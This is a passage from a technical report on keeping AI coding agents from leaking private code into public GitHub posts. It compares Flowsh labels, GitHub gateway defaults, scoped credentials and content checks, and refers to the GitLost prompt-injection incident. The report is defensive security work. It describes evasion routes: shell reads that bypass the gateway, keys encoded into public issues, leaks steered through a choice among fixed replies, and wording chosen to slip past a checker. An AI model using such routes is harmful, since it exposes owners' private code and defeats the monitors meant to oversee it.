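2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to the command's label.
3. The proxy checks the label before each network request and blocks the request if the policy forbids it.
4. Flowsh holds any changes to files until the command finishes, then applies them or asks the user.
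5. The command's output and the files it wrote receive the final label.

Flowsh stores the label with the file, so if an agent saves private code in its notes, a later session that opens the notes gets the label too.

The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but the completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it reduced requests by a factor of 22.5, and the completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test with 19 prompt injection cases and nobody to approve actions, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after the injection.

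These results are strong evidence that labels can stop attacks without constant approvals. An organisation can't use them to predict how many harmless GitHub comments it would lose, because that depends on how often its agents read private code before posting.

### GitHub's default for public repositories

GitHub Next wrote in its post that Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy but did not yet enforce it, and so could not prevent leaks between repositories. By April 2026 there was a check on writes, according to GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the guide to the gateway that handles the agent's tool calls. Each output had a list of secrecy tags it would accept, but GitHub derived that list from the repositories the agent was allowed to read. If the agent could read one private repository, its outputs accepted that repository's tag, and if it could read everything, they accepted everything, so the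 check did not stop an agent from publishing what it was allowed to read.

GitHub has since added two protections that depend on whether a repository is public. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration* gives the current defaults:

- If the gateway detects that it is running in a public repository, it lets the agent's GitHub tools read only public repositories.
- If the output goes to a public repository, the gateway blocks any agent that has a secrecy tag, whatever the list of accepted tags contains.

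Either protection should have stopped GitLost, provided the agent fetched the private README through the gateway.

A workflow's author can opt out with a setting called `private-to-public-flows`. GitHub merged the code for it on 12 July 2026, less than a week after Noma disclosed GitLost. Setting it to `allow` turns off both protections, while listing particular servers exempts only those servers from the second. Strict mode rejects `allow` but still accepts a list.

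Some organisations will need the opt-out. For example, a workflow in a public documentation repository may have to read private product code, which the first protection prevents. Choosing `allow` restores that access but also removes the block on publishing what the agent reads.

The second protection may also have a gap. GitHub's configuration reference describes the destination as always the workflow's own repository, but workflows can post to other repositories. The protection might therefore treat a post from a private repository's workflow as private even when it will appear in public. An organisation with such workflows should test this case before relying on the default.

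### A credential for one repository

If an agent's credential covers only the public task repository, the agent can't fetch private code from GitHub, so there are no such reads to track. GitHub enforces the credential's limits on its own servers, so they apply however the agent makes the request. A setting that limits only the agent's GitHub tools is weaker, because if a shell command can read a broader token, the agent may be able to use that token directly.

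GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends a GitHub App over a personal access token for access to several repositories. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, a workflow can create a short-lived token for the app that covers only the current repository unless the workflow's author lists others. Narrow access therefore takes the least effort to set up.

An agent with a credential for one private repository still needs a limit on where it can post, because an app can open an issue on a public repository even if nobody has installed it there.

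When a task needs both private and public repositories, an organisation can split it between two agents. One reads the private code and reports to a developer. The other has a credential for public repositories only and writes the public reply. The developer decides what to pass on to the second agent. If the first agent sent its report straight to the second, the second could publish anything in it.

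### Harmless posts that labels stop

An agent that has read one private file can no longer post anything in public, even a greeting. An agent that runs for hours will probably read something private early on and be unable to post for the rest of the session. The organisation can start a new session for each task, but a new session that opens the old one's notes gets the same label.

One remedy is to keep private text out of the main model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the "Dual LLM" pattern, which FIDES uses for untrusted data. The main model receives a variable name instead of the text, and a second, quarantined model reads the text and answers questions about it. Microsoft suggests extending the pattern to confidential data and restricting the form of the answers.

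An agent that has read private code can still leak information about it when limited to approved replies. If the agent may choose among eight replies, an attacker who could steer the choice would need only seven posts to work out the discount rule's three numbers.

Labels are also coarse. GitHub's secrecy tags cover a whole repository, although much of a private repository may be public libraries. In Flowsh, one label covers a whole file, and opening the file counts as reading all of it. If the monitor loses a record, Flowsh treats the command as though it could have read any file on the machine.

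Flowsh is even coarser with network data because it gives each server a single label. It would treat a public issue and a private file from github.com the same way, and it couldn't tell a public comment from a private one. GitHub's gateway can tell them apart because it examines each tool call and response. So a coding agent with a shell would need both kinds of tracking.

### Private data that escapes the labels

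GitHub's gateway can label only the data that passes through it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent under an attacker's control can use a shell to read configuration files, keys and workflow logs, then encode them in a public issue, pull request or comment. If a workflow copies a private library into the task repository's folder before the agent starts, the agent can also open the library as an ordinary file, without going through the gateway.

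The gateway has a proxy mode that applies the same rules to GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`. The mode covers requests to GitHub but not a command such as `cat`, which displays a file already on the machine.

Flowsh can track local files, but somebody has to choose the label for files that don't have one yet. Kim and colleagues' example configuration labels such files as readable only by the user. This is a safe choice, but an agent that opens an existing local copy of a public repository will then appear to have read private data. The same example treats the agent's starting context as trusted and public, so if a developer pasted a private function into the prompt, the agent could publish it without breaking any rule.

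### Letting a content check release a post

When a labelled agent tries to post in public, the system can either ask a person to approve the post or let a content check decide. A person who gets many of these requests may approve a leak out of habit. The content check compares the post with private code, and only posts by labelled agents need to be checked.

In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 posts leak private code. Here we also assume that the agents had read private code before writing 1,000 of the posts, including the ten leaks. The table uses the same detection rates as before, from the best language-model judges that Meeus and colleagues tested.

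| Rule | Leaks stopped, out of 10 | Harmless posts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Check every post, flagging 1% of harmless ones | 6.8 | 100 |
| Refuse every post from a labelled agent | 10 | 990 |
| Check only labelled posts, flagging 1% of harmless ones | 6.8 | 10 |
| Check only labelled posts, flagging 10% of harmless ones | 8.3 | 99 |

Adding labels to the 1% check removes nine tenths of the false alarms, and 41% of the remaining alarms are real, up from 6%. The organisation could instead use the looser threshold, which would stop 1.5 more leaks with as many false alarms as before. The gain might be smaller in practice, because an agent that has just read private code is more likely to write about the same subject, so its harmless posts may resemble that code more closely.

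Tracking can also make the comparison more accurate. The gateway keeps a machine-readable log of the messages that pass through it, and an organisation could use the log to list the private files an agent has fetched. If there are only a dozen, the check can compare the post with all of them instead of searching the whole private corpus and risking missing the right file. The check could also look for much shorter runs of matching tokens, since a dozen files produce fewer accidental matches than a whole corpus. An exclusion set would still be useful for any public code in those files.

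But letting a content check release labelled posts brings back the errors that labels avoided. When the monitor refused every labelled post, the wording made no difference. With the check, about three leaks in ten get past it at the 1% setting, and an attacker can ask for whatever wording it is most likely to miss. GitHub Next gives a similar reason for not relying on filters that look for malicious text in an agent's input. Attackers learn to rephrase their instructions, and if maintainers make a filter too strict, false positives make the system unusable.

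Integrity labels can limit this risk. The organisation could let the content check release a labelled post only if the agent has read nothing untrusted, and send the rest to a person. The check would then deal mainly with accidents, in which nobody has chosen the wording to get past it. It could still miss an English description that an agent wrote in good faith.

An agent that answers strangers' issues reads untrusted text every time, so under this rule a person would have to review each public reply it wrote after reading private code. GitHub's integrity filter can reduce that work by letting a maintainer read an issue first and approve it, so that the agent may treat it as trusted. This works only if the maintainer notices any planted instructions, and a busy maintainer might have approved the ones in GitLost.

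Unlabelled posts also need a content check, because the tracking may have missed private code that the agent read. The organisation could check these posts using exact fingerprints with a strict threshold, which would catch pasted code and raise few false alarms.
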